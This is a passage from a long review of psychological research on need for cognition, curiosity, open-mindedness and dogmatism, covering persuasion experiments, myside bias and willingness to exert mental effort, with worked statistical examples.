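Mussel (2010), in *Epistemic curiosity and related constructs*, extended the comparison to curiosity and the ideas facet of openness. If curiosity were a distinct trait, curiosity scales should correlate more highly with each other than with scales of other traits. In two studies with 586 people in total, curiosity scales correlated about as highly with need for cognition, typical intellectual engagement and openness to ideas (.59 and .57 on average) as with each other (.60 and .59). A single factor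 explained the answers to all these scales reasonably well.

Mussel's result is good evidence that curiosity scales don't measure anything the other scales miss, but weaker evidence that all the scales measure exactly the same thing, because a correlation of .60 leaves 64 percent of the variance unshared. The curiosity scales may differ from need for cognition about as much as they differ from one another. The sample sizes in Litman and Mussel's first two studies also add up to 586, so the evidence for two types of curiosity and the evidence for one broad trait probably came from the same people. The two findings are compatible, since a broad trait can have distinguishable parts.

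The table lists the correlations with need for cognition in order. Tian and colleagues' figures for perceptual and social curiosity show that the overlap is limited to curiosity about ideas. Social curiosity is interest in how other people think, feel and behave.

| Measure | Correlation with need for cognition | Shared variance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth facet of openness | .80 | 64% | Pearman |
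| Typical intellectual engagement | .78 | 61% | Woo and colleagues |
| Openness as a whole | .76 | 58% | Pearman |
| Epistemic curiosity | .60 | 36% | Tian and colleagues |
| Perceptual curiosity | .32 | 10% | Tian and colleagues |
| Social curiosity | .14 | 2% | Tian and colleagues |
| Unconventionality facet of openness | .12 | 1% | Pearman |

After correction for unreliability, the correlation between need for cognition and epistemic curiosity rises to about .69. This is strong, but well below the correlation of about 1 we would expect if the two were the same.

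### Evidence that the traits differ

Fleischhauer and colleagues (2010) argued that need for cognition is a separate trait. They found that need for cognition and openness to ideas each improved the prediction of further measures, even when the model already included the other trait. Need for cognition better predicted goal-oriented behaviour and how people allocated their attention, which they measured partly through electrical activity in the brain.

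Two scales can each add to a prediction even when they measure the same trait. If each scale has a reliability of .80 and the trait correlates at .40 with an outcome, one scale explains 12.8 percent of the variance in the outcome and both together explain 14.2 percent, because their errors partly cancel out. Fleischhauer and colleagues' stronger evidence is that the two scales they compared were related to different things, a pattern that random error would not consistently produce.

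The scales also differ in how strongly they correlate with intelligence. Stanek and Ones (2023) combined results from many earlier studies and treated need for cognition, ideas and curiosity as separate facets of Intellect. After correction for measurement error, need for cognition correlated .28 with cognitive ability, ideas .40 and curiosity .17. Each correlation is based on more than 9,000 people, and the margins of error hardly overlap, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

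Differences between items may be enough to explain those results, without assuming different motives. One widely used version of the ideas facet includes a statement about having difficulty understanding abstract ideas, and people who do well on intelligence tests will tend to disagree with it whether or not they enjoy such ideas. Typical intellectual engagement has items about reading a lot, which may be why Goff and Ackerman found that it correlated at .33 with acquired knowledge and only .11 with the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. But Fleischhauer and colleagues found that need for cognition was more closely related to solving unfamiliar problems than to knowledge.

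The case for merging need for cognition and typical intellectual engagement is therefore strong. Openness to ideas is probably also the same trait, once we set aside items about ability. Interest curiosity is closely related but distinguishable, because people can enjoy hard thinking without wanting to know anything new, or want to know new things without enjoying hard thinking. Ruth's crosswords give her plenty to think about but teach her very little, while someone who loves documentaries may learn a great deal without effort.

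The remaining labels refer to different things. Deprivation curiosity seems to be a separate motive that often accompanies interest. Intolerance of ambiguity overlaps with need for closure and dogmatism, but a person can have it and still change their mind easily. The values facet of openness mostly measures political and religious views. Researchers can therefore reasonably treat findings about typical intellectual engagement or openness to ideas as evidence about need for cognition, but a finding about openness as a whole may depend on the respondents' politics.

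## Experiments on how people treat arguments

Experimenters can rely less on people's descriptions of their own thinking by giving them arguments and measuring how their opinions change. When people have no strong views on a subject, the quality of an argument has more effect on those high in need for cognition. But neither need for cognition nor dogmatism nor actively open-minded thinking reliably predicts how much people favour their own side on subjects they care about.

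### Two routes to persuasion

By the 1970s psychologists had found that almost any feature of a message, such as an expert speaker, increased persuasion in some studies, reduced it in others and had no effect in the rest. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, explain these mixed results by how much careful thought the audience gives the arguments, which they call elaboration. The likelihood of elaboration depends on motivation and ability. Motivation depends partly on need for cognition and whether the topic affects the person, while distraction or lack of knowledge can reduce ability.

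When people think carefully, they change their attitude if the arguments prompt mostly favourable thoughts. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route. When people think little, they rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise or the sheer number of arguments, which is the peripheral route. Most cases fall between the two, and people rely more on arguments and less on cues as they think harder.

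Suppose Ruth and Tom receive a leaflet proposing a new local tax. Ruth checks the figures, while Tom notices that an accountant he trusts wrote the leaflet. Both may end up in favour, but the model predicts that Ruth's opinion will last longer, guide her behaviour more and hold up better against counterarguments.

Petty and Cacioppo assume that people want correct attitudes, but their model allows for biased elaboration, in which a person thinks carefully but their existing attitude guides the thoughts that come to mind. Such a person would also follow the central route and end up with a durable opinion.

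### Strong and weak arguments

To measure how much people think about a message, researchers give some of them strong arguments for a proposal and others weak arguments for the same proposal. Careful reading makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less persuasive, so the more carefully people read, the more the two groups' attitudes should differ. Average agreement would be a poor measure because these two effects can offset each other.

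Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris used this method in 1983. In one experiment, which *Need for Cognition* summarizes, students read arguments for a new comprehensive exam. Those high in need for cognition were more favourable when the arguments were strong than when they were weak, and argument quality made less difference to the others. Students presumably didn't want another exam, so the high scorers were not simply defending what suited them, but few of them can have had deep convictions about the exam.

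Cacioppo and colleagues found the same pattern in 1986. People who scored low in need for cognition seemed able to judge the arguments but disinclined to make the effort. In a second study, they asked people about the candidates roughly eight weeks before the 1984 presidential election. High scorers' attitudes predicted how they later said they had voted better than low scorers' attitudes did. Briñol and Petty report that low scorers examine a message more closely if it affects them personally, comes from a source that may be untrustworthy, or says something surprising.

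Researchers usually choose the arguments by pilot testing. They class an argument as strong if people who think about it have mainly favourable thoughts, and weak if they have mainly unfavourable ones. High scorers therefore respond more to arguments that other careful readers find convincing, which are usually but not always sound.

The effect is well known but has been hard to reproduce. According to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, part of a public record of replications, a project with 2,365 participants found that strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones, but did not find that need for cognition changed the difference. Critics blamed the failure on the project's six-item measure. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, then tried the critics' improved procedure on 1,219 people in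 nine places. They found a much smaller effect than the critics had, and could not confirm that the improved procedure worked better than the old one.

Even the smaller effect matters, because it implies that each extra standard deviation of need for cognition widens the gap between reactions to strong and weak arguments by about 0.3 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.15 to nearly 0.5. The average gap in the larger project was a little over a third of a standard deviation. If both figures are right, the gap is about 0.7 for people one standard deviation above the average in need for cognition, while people one standard deviation below it hardly distinguish strong arguments from weak ones.

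### Opinions that last

In 1992 Curtis Haugtvedt and Petty tested the prediction that opinions last longer when people have thought carefully about them. In their first study, people high and low in need for cognition formed equally favourable attitudes to a new answering machine after seeing an advertisement. Two days later, the high scorers' attitudes had weakened less. In the second study, a message about the safety of a food additive changed both groups' attitudes by a similar amount. Both groups then read a message arguing the opposite, and the high scorers' new attitudes changed less.

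It mattered that both groups started at the same point, because if the high scorers had been more persuaded to begin with, they might have stayed ahead without being any more resistant. *Persuasive Communication of Risk Information* reports a field experiment in which need for cognition was also related to how long attitudes lasted, so the evidence on persistence doesn't come only from laboratory studies of advertisements.

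Briñol and Petty describe a 1998 study of pairs making a joint decision, in which people high in need for cognition produced more valid arguments, were better at persuading their partners and were harder for their partners to persuade. These tendencies help the pair when the high scorer starts with the better view, but could lead the pair away from the right answer when the high scorer starts with the worse one.

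### Is resistance a sign of dogmatism?

A person who resists a counterargument may be dogmatic, or may have better reasons for their view than the argument gives against it. Suppose Ruth and Tom have no opinion about a food additive until they read an article saying it is harmful, after which both put the odds of harm at 8 to 1. Ruth was convinced by three independent arguments, each of which doubled the odds, and Tom by the fact that the writer is a toxicologist. They then read an article by an equally eminent toxicologist who says the additive is safe and gives one argument, which is strong enough to halve the odds. For Tom the two experts cancel out, and he returns to even odds. Ruth now has three arguments for harm and one equally strong argument against, so she should end at 4 to 1, or 80 percent. She resists the second article much more than Tom does, even though she gives all the evidence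 enough weight.

But Ruth would also end at 4 to 1 if the second article had contained three good arguments and she had unfairly dismissed two of them. We can't tell from her final opinion which happened. A better test would vary the quality of the counterarguments. If Ruth resists because she has good reasons, strong ones should move her considerably more than weak ones, whereas a dogmatic person would resist both.

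Researchers can also reverse the order of the messages. If two messages are equally strong, people should reach the same opinion whichever they read first. Briñol and Petty report that when information comes as two distinct sides, as in a trial, people high in need for cognition are more influenced by the side they hear first than people low in it are. They think about that side, draw a conclusion, and then judge the other side in light of it.

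The resulting error could be large. Suppose the prosecution and the defence each present a case that favours their own side by 8 to 1. A juror who starts at even odds and weighs both cases properly should end at even odds. A juror who gives the second case half its proper weight will end at about 2.8 to 1, or 74 percent, in favour of whichever side spoke first. So at least part of the resistance in experiments like Haugtvedt and Petty's may come from giving later evidence too little weight.

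When the information arrives in a continuous stream instead of two blocks, low scorers rely more than high scorers on what came first. Briñol and Petty's explanation is that people who think little may settle on an early impression and ignore the rest. High scorers can also hold on to a first impression, but because they have thought too much about it.

In other experiments, people who resisted an attack on their opinion became more certain of it, mainly if they had thought hard about the attack. This can be reasonable if they expected a good case against them and the best their opponent could offer was weak, since that is some evidence for their view. But people who gain confidence from every attack, whatever its quality, aren't learning from the attacks.

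### When thinking favours one side

People can become more extreme without hearing any arguments. In a 1994 experiment that Briñol and Petty describe, after a period of reflection, people high in need for cognition moved further in the direction they already leaned. Reflection can help people notice consequences of what they already know, but a shift they could have predicted before they started thinking breaks Bayes's rule.

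When researchers explicitly told people to think, however, low scorers sometimes became more extreme than high scorers. Briñol and Petty suggest that high scorers consider all sides of an issue when they set out to think about it. If so, they may be able to think even-handedly but not always do so when their minds wander to a subject they like.

People high in need for cognition also pay more attention to their own thinking, and sometimes correct it. In two studies, people reported how hard they were to persuade and then read persuasive messages. Among low scorers, those who considered themselves hard to persuade changed their minds less. Among high scorers, the tendency was the opposite, apparently because those who thought themselves stubborn tried to be more open. People can make this kind of correction only for biases they know about. Mood, for example, can bias the thoughts of high scorers,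 but few readers consider whether a good mood made an article more convincing.

In a more encouraging 1996 experiment by CarolAnne Kardash and Roberta Scholes, students read mixed evidence on whether HIV causes AIDS and wrote a conclusion. Students were more likely to write that the evidence they had read was inconclusive if they were higher in need for cognition, had less extreme views to begin with, or were less inclined to think of knowledge as certain. However, a student could describe the text accurately without changing their mind, which is harder.

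Researchers have proposed two opposing accounts of how better reasoners treat evidence on political questions. According to the motivated sophistication account, they are better at twisting it to suit their side. According to the classical reasoning account, they are more accurate whichever side it favours. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* reviews both. The evidence for motivated sophistication mainly concerns scientific reasoning, numerical skill and cognitive reflection, comes almost entirely from the United States, and covers a few heated subjects such as gun control, climate change and COVID-19. The results for need for cognition conflict. Haugtvedt and Petty's high scorers criticized opposing information more harshly, but in some other studies people high in need for cognition or in aspects of open-mindedness were the least biased, including about climate change.

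Part of the conflict comes from counting any agreement with one's own side as bias. Someone who accepts the evidence for climate change is right to rate good arguments for it above bad arguments against it, even though this favours their own side.

### How researchers measure myside bias

Most studies of myside bias use one of two tasks. One is argument generation, which David Perkins developed in the 1980s. People list arguments on both sides of an issue, and the researcher subtracts the number against their opinion from the number for it. If Ruth supports a tax cut and lists six arguments for it and two against, her score is 4. The score alone doesn't prove bias, because there may be more arguments for tax cuts. But if opponents also list more arguments for their own side, the number of arguments available can't explain both results.

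In argument evaluation, people rate arguments that other people have written. A simple model of their ratings is

rating = c + s · quality + m · agreement,

where c is a constant, s is how much the quality of an argument affects the rating, and m is the bonus a person gives to arguments for their own side. Suppose quality is 0 for a weak argument and 1 for a strong one, and agreement is 0 for the other side and 1 for one's own. The table gives invented ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Ruth has c = 1.5, s = 1.5 and m = 1, and Tom has c = 2, s = 0.5 and m = 1.

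| Argument | Ruth's rating | Tom's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, other side | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Weak, own side | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Strong, other side | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Strong, own side | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Ruth is much better than Tom at telling strong arguments from weak ones. She would rate a strong argument against her view above a weak one for it, and Tom would not. But both add one point to their ratings of arguments for their own side, so they have the same myside bias.

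The Argument Evaluation Test, which Stanovich and West introduced in 1997, separates the two abilities in a similar way. It compares each person's ratings of arguments with both the arguments' quality and the person's own opinions. Stanovich and Toplak report that people high in actively open-minded thinking judged arguments better, even after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability. Dogmatic people tended to do worse. In a later Finnish study with the same test, need for cognition was unrelated to how well people recognized strong counterarguments once the researchers controlled for participants' opinions. The advantage that people high in need for cognition have with arguments about exams may not extend to subjects they have already made up their minds about.

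### Traits that fail to predict myside bias

According to most studies, these traits do not make people less one-sided. In 2003 Toplak and Stanovich asked 112 students to generate arguments on three issues. The students produced more arguments for their own side on every issue, but the size of this bias was unrelated to need for cognition, dogmatism or actively open-minded thinking. The bias was smaller among students who had spent more years at university.

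Later results were mostly similar. In 2007 Robyn Macpherson and Stanovich measured myside bias in generating arguments and in evaluating evidence, and compared each with need for cognition and open-mindedness. According to Stanovich and Toplak, none of the four correlations was significant. The same year, Stanovich and West reported experiments in which more than 1,400 students judged factual claims without being prompted to be impartial. Smokers and non-smokers, for instance, judged a claim about smoking. Thinking dispositions again made little difference to how far people's judgments followed their own position. In 2022 Brian Guay and Christopher Johnston found that neither openness nor a need for certainty predicted the size of myside bias in political reasoning.

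The reviews don't always describe these studies in the same way. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* cites Macpherson and Stanovich's study as finding no relation when people generated arguments, but also as finding that people high in need for cognition tended to be more biased when they evaluated an experiment. It also cites a 2008 study by Stanovich and West as evidence that some of these traits reduce bias about abortion and the drinking age, while Stanovich and Toplak call the relations in that study negligible. The correlations were presumably small enough to allow either description.

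A single null result is also weak evidence, because myside bias is a difference between two scores, and differences are hard to measure reliably. Suppose ratings of arguments for one's own side and for the other side each have a reliability of .80 and correlate at .60. Their difference then has a reliability of only (.80 − .60) / (1 − .60) = .50. If open-mindedness, measured with a reliability of .84, truly correlated at −.30 with the bias, the observed correlation would be about −.19. A study of 112 people would fail to detect that nearly half the time. Several studies, one with over a thousand participants, would be much less likely to all miss it. A strong relation therefore seems unlikely, though a weak one is still possible.

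### The dispute over climate change

In 2016 Dan Kahan and Jonathan Corbin reported that, in their American survey, liberals and conservatives who scored high on actively open-minded thinking disagreed more about climate change than those who scored low. If open-minded people weigh evidence better, we would expect them to disagree less on a question that science can answer.

A wider gap doesn't have to mean more bias on both sides. Suppose that among people who score low on open-mindedness, 50 percent of liberals and 40 percent of conservatives accept that humans are warming the climate, and that among high scorers the figures are 90 and 40 percent. The gap grows from 10 points to 50, but only because more liberals are right. In this invented case, open-mindedness would have made conservatives neither more nor less accurate. A survey taken at one time also can't show how anyone responded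 to evidence. Liberals and conservatives who look for information may find different information because they read different newspapers.

Baron replied that people can endorse standards of good thinking and still not apply them where they are strongly committed. Baron and Streicher (2021), in *Generality of individual differences in actively open-minded thinking*, likewise treat the questionnaires as measures of how far people endorse these standards.

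This is a plausible reason why open-mindedness might fail to reduce polarization, but it doesn't explain why polarization would increase. If high scorers stop applying their standards when the subject is climate change, they should be about as polarized as everyone else.

The political divide may not widen with open-mindedness. In 2018 Neil Stenhouse and colleagues looked for this pattern in attitudes to climate change and found no significant evidence that the gap between liberals and conservatives depended on open-mindedness. In 2019 April Eichmeier and Stenhouse asked people to rate the strength of arguments. Open-mindedness was related to which party people supported, but not to how far they favoured arguments for their own side. Conservatives score somewhat lower on open-mindedness than liberals on average, but Stanovich and Toplak report that their myside bias is no larger.

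Kahan and Corbin's claim that open-mindedness makes polarization worse is therefore doubtful. But the studies that failed to support it also found no evidence that open-mindedness reduces polarization.

### Convictions and testable beliefs

The lack of a relation is strange because avoiding myside bias is close to what actively open-minded thinking means, and because the same questionnaires predict how well people avoid most other reasoning errors. These include belief bias, in which knowledge of the world interferes with logic. For example, many people accept the argument that all living things need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are living things. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would imply that anything that needs water is alive.

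Stanovich and Toplak suggest that the difference lies in the kind of belief involved. Belief bias usually concerns testable beliefs, while myside bias concerns convictions, which people hold with emotion and treat as part of who they are. They illustrate this with an imaginary planet, Zircan, which is like Earth except that its roses are always brown. A visitor would accept the brown roses at once, but would object and argue if the inhabitants said that left-handed people were morally inferior.

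Many convictions are distal beliefs, which observation can't settle directly. The claim that health care is the second-largest item in the American federal budget is testable, whereas the belief that Americans spend too much on health care is distal. Budget figures are relevant to that belief, but someone could accept all of them and still disagree with it, because the answer also depends on what they value. Some convictions involve protected values, which people refuse to trade for money or anything else. In one study, people were worse at judging how well they could argue for a belief the closer it came to being a conviction, and they often expected to give better arguments than they could.

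This distinction complicates the comparison between Ruth and Tom. Tom's belief about antibiotics was testable and he had nothing invested in it, while Ruth's political views are convictions. Tom might be as stubborn as Ruth about how his football club treats its manager, and Ruth might drop a belief about antibiotics as quickly as Tom did. To compare them as people, we would have to see how both handle the same kind of belief.

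Stanovich and Toplak suggest that myside bias may depend more on the belief than on the person. Someone who is very one-sided about one issue is not especially likely to be one-sided about another, but some issues reliably produce more bias than others. In Stanovich and West's 2008 experiments, the strength and content of people's opinions predicted the size of their bias, but their cognitive ability did not. On this view, some beliefs spread partly because they are hard to dislodge with contrary evidence, for instance when they include the claim that critics are corrupt.

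The lack of consistency across issues is weaker evidence against a personal trait than it seems. If a trait correlated at .30 with bias on each of two issues, and nothing else connected the two biases, they would correlate with each other at only .09. Most studies would not detect a correlation that small. How much evidence changes a belief must also depend partly on who holds it, since an opinion about nuclear power can be a conviction for an activist and a passing thought for someone else.

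There are also competing explanations of why open-minded people don't apply their reasoning skills to their convictions. In many reasoning problems, people have some sense that two answers conflict, which gives them a reason to stop and think. Stanovich and Toplak suggest that when people judge an argument they like, nothing may alert them to a problem. Alternatively, they may notice the conflict but be too committed to their view. If people only failed to notice the conflict, showing them arguments from both sides and telling them to be objective should especially help those who are open-minded.

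Stanovich and Toplak also argue that some myside bias is not an error. One reason is knowledge projection, the use of existing beliefs to judge new evidence. Another is that keeping a belief can have practical benefits. Ruth's opinion about taxes has almost no effect on tax rates, but she might lose friends if she changed it. Keeping it could then be in her interest, although that would give her no reason to think it was true.

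### Rating bad arguments

Pinja Marin, Marjaana Lindeman and Annika Svedholm-Häkkinen measured several of these traits together in *Susceptibility to poor arguments* (2024). They asked 1,325 Finns to rate 50 fallacies, or badly reasoned arguments, about cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power. Half of the fallacies supported each side. One opposed nuclear power on the grounds that splitting atoms by force is unnatural. The researchers told participants to be objective and consider only how well each conclusion was justified.

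They still favoured their own side, rating fallacies that supported their attitudes 2.63 on average and those that opposed them 1.98, on a scale from 1 ("very poorly justified") to 5 ("very well justified"). Their attitudes explained about 21 percent of the variance in ratings on average, and a combined measure of thinking styles and scientific reasoning explained a further 7 percent.

The researchers predicted ratings of agreeable and disagreeable fallacies separately, controlling for the other traits each time. The table converts their results into points on the rating scale. Each row gives the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a trait, and the last column gives the change in the 0.65-point gap between the two kinds of fallacy.

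| Trait | Fallacies for own side | Fallacies for other side | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Need for cognition | 0.00 | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| Cognitive reflection | −0.07 | +0.02 | −0.09 |
| Scientific reasoning | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Trust in intuition | +0.09 | +0.03 | +0.06 |

Open-minded people rated bad arguments of both kinds more harshly, by nearly the same amount, so their myside bias was almost as large as anyone else's. The researchers suggest that earlier studies found no relation because subtracting one rating from the other removes what open-minded people do better. In the earlier formula, open-mindedness may go with a larger s but leave m unchanged.

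This is the most useful explanation available because it accounts for both the successes and the failure of the open-mindedness questionnaires. The result also counts against the idea that open-minded people merely fail to notice a conflict. These participants saw both sides and had instructions to be objective, but open-mindedness still hardly narrowed the gap.

By contrast, people with a higher need for cognition were slightly more critical of bad arguments against their views, but not of bad arguments for them. The effect is tiny, but it is what we would expect if people like Ruth mainly analyze their opponents' arguments rather than their own. Need for cognition had a simple correlation of −.24 with acceptance of fallacies overall, but this nearly vanished once the researchers controlled for the other traits, age, and familiarity with argumentation.

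Scientific reasoning and cognitive reflection narrowed the gap most. Both are partly abilities, and the study didn't measure intelligence. Ratings of agreeable fallacies also had more room to fall, because most people already rated the disagreeable ones close to the bottom of the scale.

The analysis covered only bad arguments, so it can't distinguish people who are good at detecting fallacies from people who give every argument a low rating. The participants also rated 20 strong arguments, but the researchers used these only as filler.

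The study weakens the defence that myside bias is rational. A supporter of nuclear power may have good reason to doubt a report that it is dangerous, but has no reason to rate an insult to its opponents as a good argument. The defence works better for some other fallacies. "Nobody has shown that this food is harmful" is a poor argument if nobody has studied the food and a fairly good one after hundreds of careful studies, so a person's background knowledge should affect how they rate it.

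### Open-mindedness and extreme politics

In *Trust and Contested Beliefs* (2025), Stanovich and Toplak examined whether open-minded people avoid the extremes of their own side. They gave 682 American adults nine doubtful or exaggerated claims expected to appeal to liberals. One was that Donald Trump's campaign had staged the July 2024 attempt to assassinate him, which 29 percent accepted to some degree. Another was that most living white Americans are descended from slave owners, which 46 percent accepted.

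More liberal participants were more likely to accept each of the nine claims. Open-minded participants tended to be more liberal, but they were significantly less likely to accept five of the claims and not significantly more likely to accept any. Acceptance of the claim about the assassination attempt correlated .34 with liberalism and −.15 with open-mindedness. Among people with equally liberal views, the coefficient for open-mindedness would be about −.31.

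More open-minded people also tended to support political violence less and hold fewer anti-democratic attitudes, while more liberal people tended to score slightly higher on both in this sample. Because Stanovich and Toplak chose claims to tempt liberals, the study can't show whether conservatives would do better or worse with claims chosen to tempt them.

These results can be consistent with the finding that open-mindedness doesn't predict myside bias. Testing for the bias means checking whether political views matter less among open-minded people. If open-minded liberals and open-minded conservatives are both half a point more sceptical of a claim than others on their side, the gap between liberals and conservatives stays the same. The correlations fit that pattern as well as they fit a reduction in bias, and the Finnish participants showed that pattern.

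Another possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with most statements. They would accept more of the claims, and they would also get low open-mindedness scores because most of the items are reversed. This probably isn't the whole explanation. Participants also judged conspiracy theories, some false and some historically confirmed, and a tendency to agree should have affected belief in both kinds. Open-mindedness correlated at −.38 with belief in the false ones but at .04 with belief in the true ones.

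PsyPost describes a 2026 journal article by Stanovich and Toplak with the same number of participants and the same main results, so the article is probably a second report of the same survey rather than a replication. Stanovich and Toplak plan to investigate next whether intelligence explains the apparent benefits of open-mindedness.

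## Experiments on effort, information search and accuracy

Opinions about taxes and nuclear power can't be checked against a right answer, so it is hard to say how much a piece of evidence should change them. Some researchers therefore measure how people behave on tasks that do have right answers, such as judging which of two boxes contains more dots. In these tasks, people high in need for cognition are slightly more willing than others to do hard mental work. Dogmatic people look for slightly less information, and they lower their confidence less when that information shows they were wrong. In the larger samples, these effects explain only about 1 to 3 percent of the differences between people.

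### What people will pay to avoid thinking

Need for cognition scores depend on what people say they enjoy. Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, measured this preference in money instead. Their participants first practised a memory task called the n-back, in which letters appear on a screen one at a time and the participant reports whether each letter matches the one n places earlier. This is easy when n is 1, but when n is 4 the participant has to hold four letters in mind and update them every few seconds.

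Participants then chose between repeating a harder level for $2 and repeating the easiest level for less. The offer for the easy level started at $1. It went up when a participant chose the harder level and down when they chose the easy one, in steps that halved each time. After six choices, it was close to the amount that made the two options equally attractive. A participant whose offer settled at $1.20 would give up 80 cents to avoid the harder level, so the effort cut the value of the $2 to 60 percent, an effect psychologists call effort discounting.

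The choices were real because participants later repeated, for the stated pay, one of the tasks they had chosen. Pay depended on sustained effort, not correct answers, so people who expected to do badly had no financial reason to avoid the harder levels. On average, adults aged 18 to 30 gave up $1.02 to avoid the 4-back, and adults aged 63 to 88 gave up $1.60.

Participants who gave up less money tended to score higher on need for cognition, with a correlation of about .32. With only 50 participants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from .04 to .55.

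Larger samples give a weaker relation. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* (Mækelæ, Klevjer and colleagues, 2023) combined six studies with 663 people, mostly students. The average correlation between need for cognition and willingness to do the harder n-back levels was .17. With that correlation, about 55 percent of people in the upper half on need for cognition would also be in the upper half on willingness, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. Ability doesn't seem to explain the relation, because need for cognition was almost unrelated to n-back performance (.04) and still predicted people's choices after the researchers controlled for performance.

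People seem to have a fairly general attitude to mental effort. In *Domain-general cognitive motivation*, participants who wanted more money for a hard memory task also tended to want more for understanding difficult speech (a correlation of .34). In *Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain*, participants chose between an n-back task and painful heat, and those high in need for cognition chose the n-back more often.

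The original pricing procedure assumes that everyone likes the easiest level best, so a participant who would rather do the 2-back for the same money cannot show it. Zerna, Scheffel and colleagues (2023), in *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load*, removed this assumption by first asking participants which level in each pair they preferred at equal pay. Of the 116 participants, 71 valued the easiest level most, 40 valued a harder one most, and 5 had no clear favourite.

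Zerna and colleagues published their hypotheses before collecting the data. They predicted that people high in need for cognition would value the easiest level of the n-back task less than other people would, and the middle levels more, but the difference was not significant. In an unplanned analysis, high scorers valued the 4-back more, by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no clear difference at the other levels. They also found the task less unpleasant and rated its two hardest levels as less demanding. Need for cognition scores therefore predicted how people felt about the task better than what they chose.

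This failure is only weak evidence against a link. The planned test split participants into high and low halves, which ignores differences in score within each half. If the true correlation is .17, a study of 116 people that does this will miss it about 70 percent of the time. Participants also knew that they wouldn't receive the sums on the screen, so they had less reason to weigh money against effort carefully.

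### Avoiding effort without being told about it

In the demand selection task, which Wouter Kool and colleagues introduced in 2010, people have to find out which option is harder, whereas in effort discounting they already know. Participants repeatedly choose between two coloured patterns, each of which reveals a number. Depending on the number's colour, they say whether it is odd or even, or whether it is above or below five. The rule changes on 90 percent of trials with one pattern and 10 percent with the other. Most people gradually come to favour the pattern with fewer changes. In the large sample from *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, participants chose it 65 percent of the time.

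Need for cognition doesn't predict who avoids the harder pattern. Strobel, Wieder and colleagues (2020), in *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance*, tested 217 people twice, five weeks apart, with two versions of the task. Need for cognition correlated with avoidance at between −.05 and .06. Mækelæ and colleagues found a nonsignificant average correlation of .09 with choosing the harder pattern, and the correlations in their individual studies ranged from −.19 to .42.

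Unreliable measurement can't explain the result in Strobel's study. People's avoidance in the first session correlated at .61 with their avoidance in the second. When Strobel and colleagues used a statistical model to separate stable differences between people from passing influences and error, the stable part of avoidance was still unrelated to a combined trait of need for cognition and self-control.

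The demand selection task may be a poor test of whether people enjoy thinking. Switching between two trivial rules is tedious rather than challenging, so someone who loves crosswords has no particular reason to like it. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, people with higher IQs avoided the harder pattern slightly more (.21), perhaps because they identified it sooner. Mækelæ and colleagues also found that choices in the demand selection task were unrelated to effort discounting, so the two tasks can't both be good measures of a general willingness to think.

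Randez and Hélie (2024) studied what leads people to choose or avoid mental effort. Because the same task can be hard for one person and easy for another, they used an algorithm to adjust three tasks to each participant. Even then, effort put some people off and attracted others.

### Does pay matter less to people who enjoy thinking?

If people high in need for cognition think for pleasure, extra money should add little to their effort. Sandra and Otto (2018) tested this with a task in which people switch between two rules and usually slow down after each switch, though putting in more effort reduces the slowing. *Cognitive effort investment* (Kührt, Graupner and colleagues, 2023) reports that larger rewards reduced the slowing in people low in need for cognition but not in people high in it.

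Later results are mixed. Kührt and colleagues gave 148 people two tasks and recorded eight signs of effort, including reaction time, accuracy, brain activity and pupil width. People high in the combined trait of need for cognition and self-control were more accurate on the n-back task, and reward affected their reaction times differently. Most of the other measures showed no difference, and with so many tests, some of the positive results may be due to chance.

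In a 2025 study, *The Cost of Regulating Effort*, people high in need for cognition responded to reward on hard trials, contrary to what Sandra and Otto's result would suggest. The researchers suggest explaining the earlier finding by task switching: people who like thinking may get absorbed in one task and take longer to leave it, which would slow them down after a switch however hard they were trying. The evidence that need for cognition makes people indifferent to reward is therefore weak. There is better evidence that it makes them somewhat more willing to accept hard mental work, but none of these experiments gave participants a belief to defend or revise.

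### Dogmatic people look again less often

In *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty*, Schulz, Rollwage and colleagues (2020) tested whether dogmatic people seek less information even about something they have no reason to care about. They recruited 370 American adults online and then repeated the study with 364 others.

On each of 100 trials, two boxes of flickering dots appeared for less than a second. Participants judged which box held more dots and said how confident they were. They could then give up points, 5 in some blocks of trials and 20 in others, to see a clearer version in which the same box had more dots by a larger margin. Participants who declined saw two empty boxes for the same length of time. Everyone then gave a final answer, the only one that earned points, which was worth 100 if correct.

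A sensible participant pays for a second look when unsure. Suppose that people are right 60 percent of the time when unsure, and that a second look raises this to 85 percent. The look is then worth 25 points on average, more than either price. If they are right 90 percent of the time when sure, and the look raises this to 94 percent, it is worth only 4 points. Participants mostly followed this logic, looking again more often when they were less confident and when the look was cheap. Those who looked more often earned more.

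Participants then filled in several questionnaires, including Altemeyer's DOG scale. Schulz and colleagues used factor analysis to separate general dogmatism from political orientation and from the belief that one's own policies are superior. People who scored higher on dogmatism looked again less often. After adjusting for age, gender, education and performance, the standardized coefficient, which works roughly like a correlation, was −.15 in the first sample and −.10 in the second. Search accounted for 2 percent of the variance in dogmatism in the first sample and 1 percent in the second.

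The replication is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers used a one-sided test. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about .08, just above the usual cutoff of .05. The two samples combined gave a coefficient of −.12, which is unlikely to be due to chance. At that size, about 46 percent of the more dogmatic half of the population would be in the upper half on information search.

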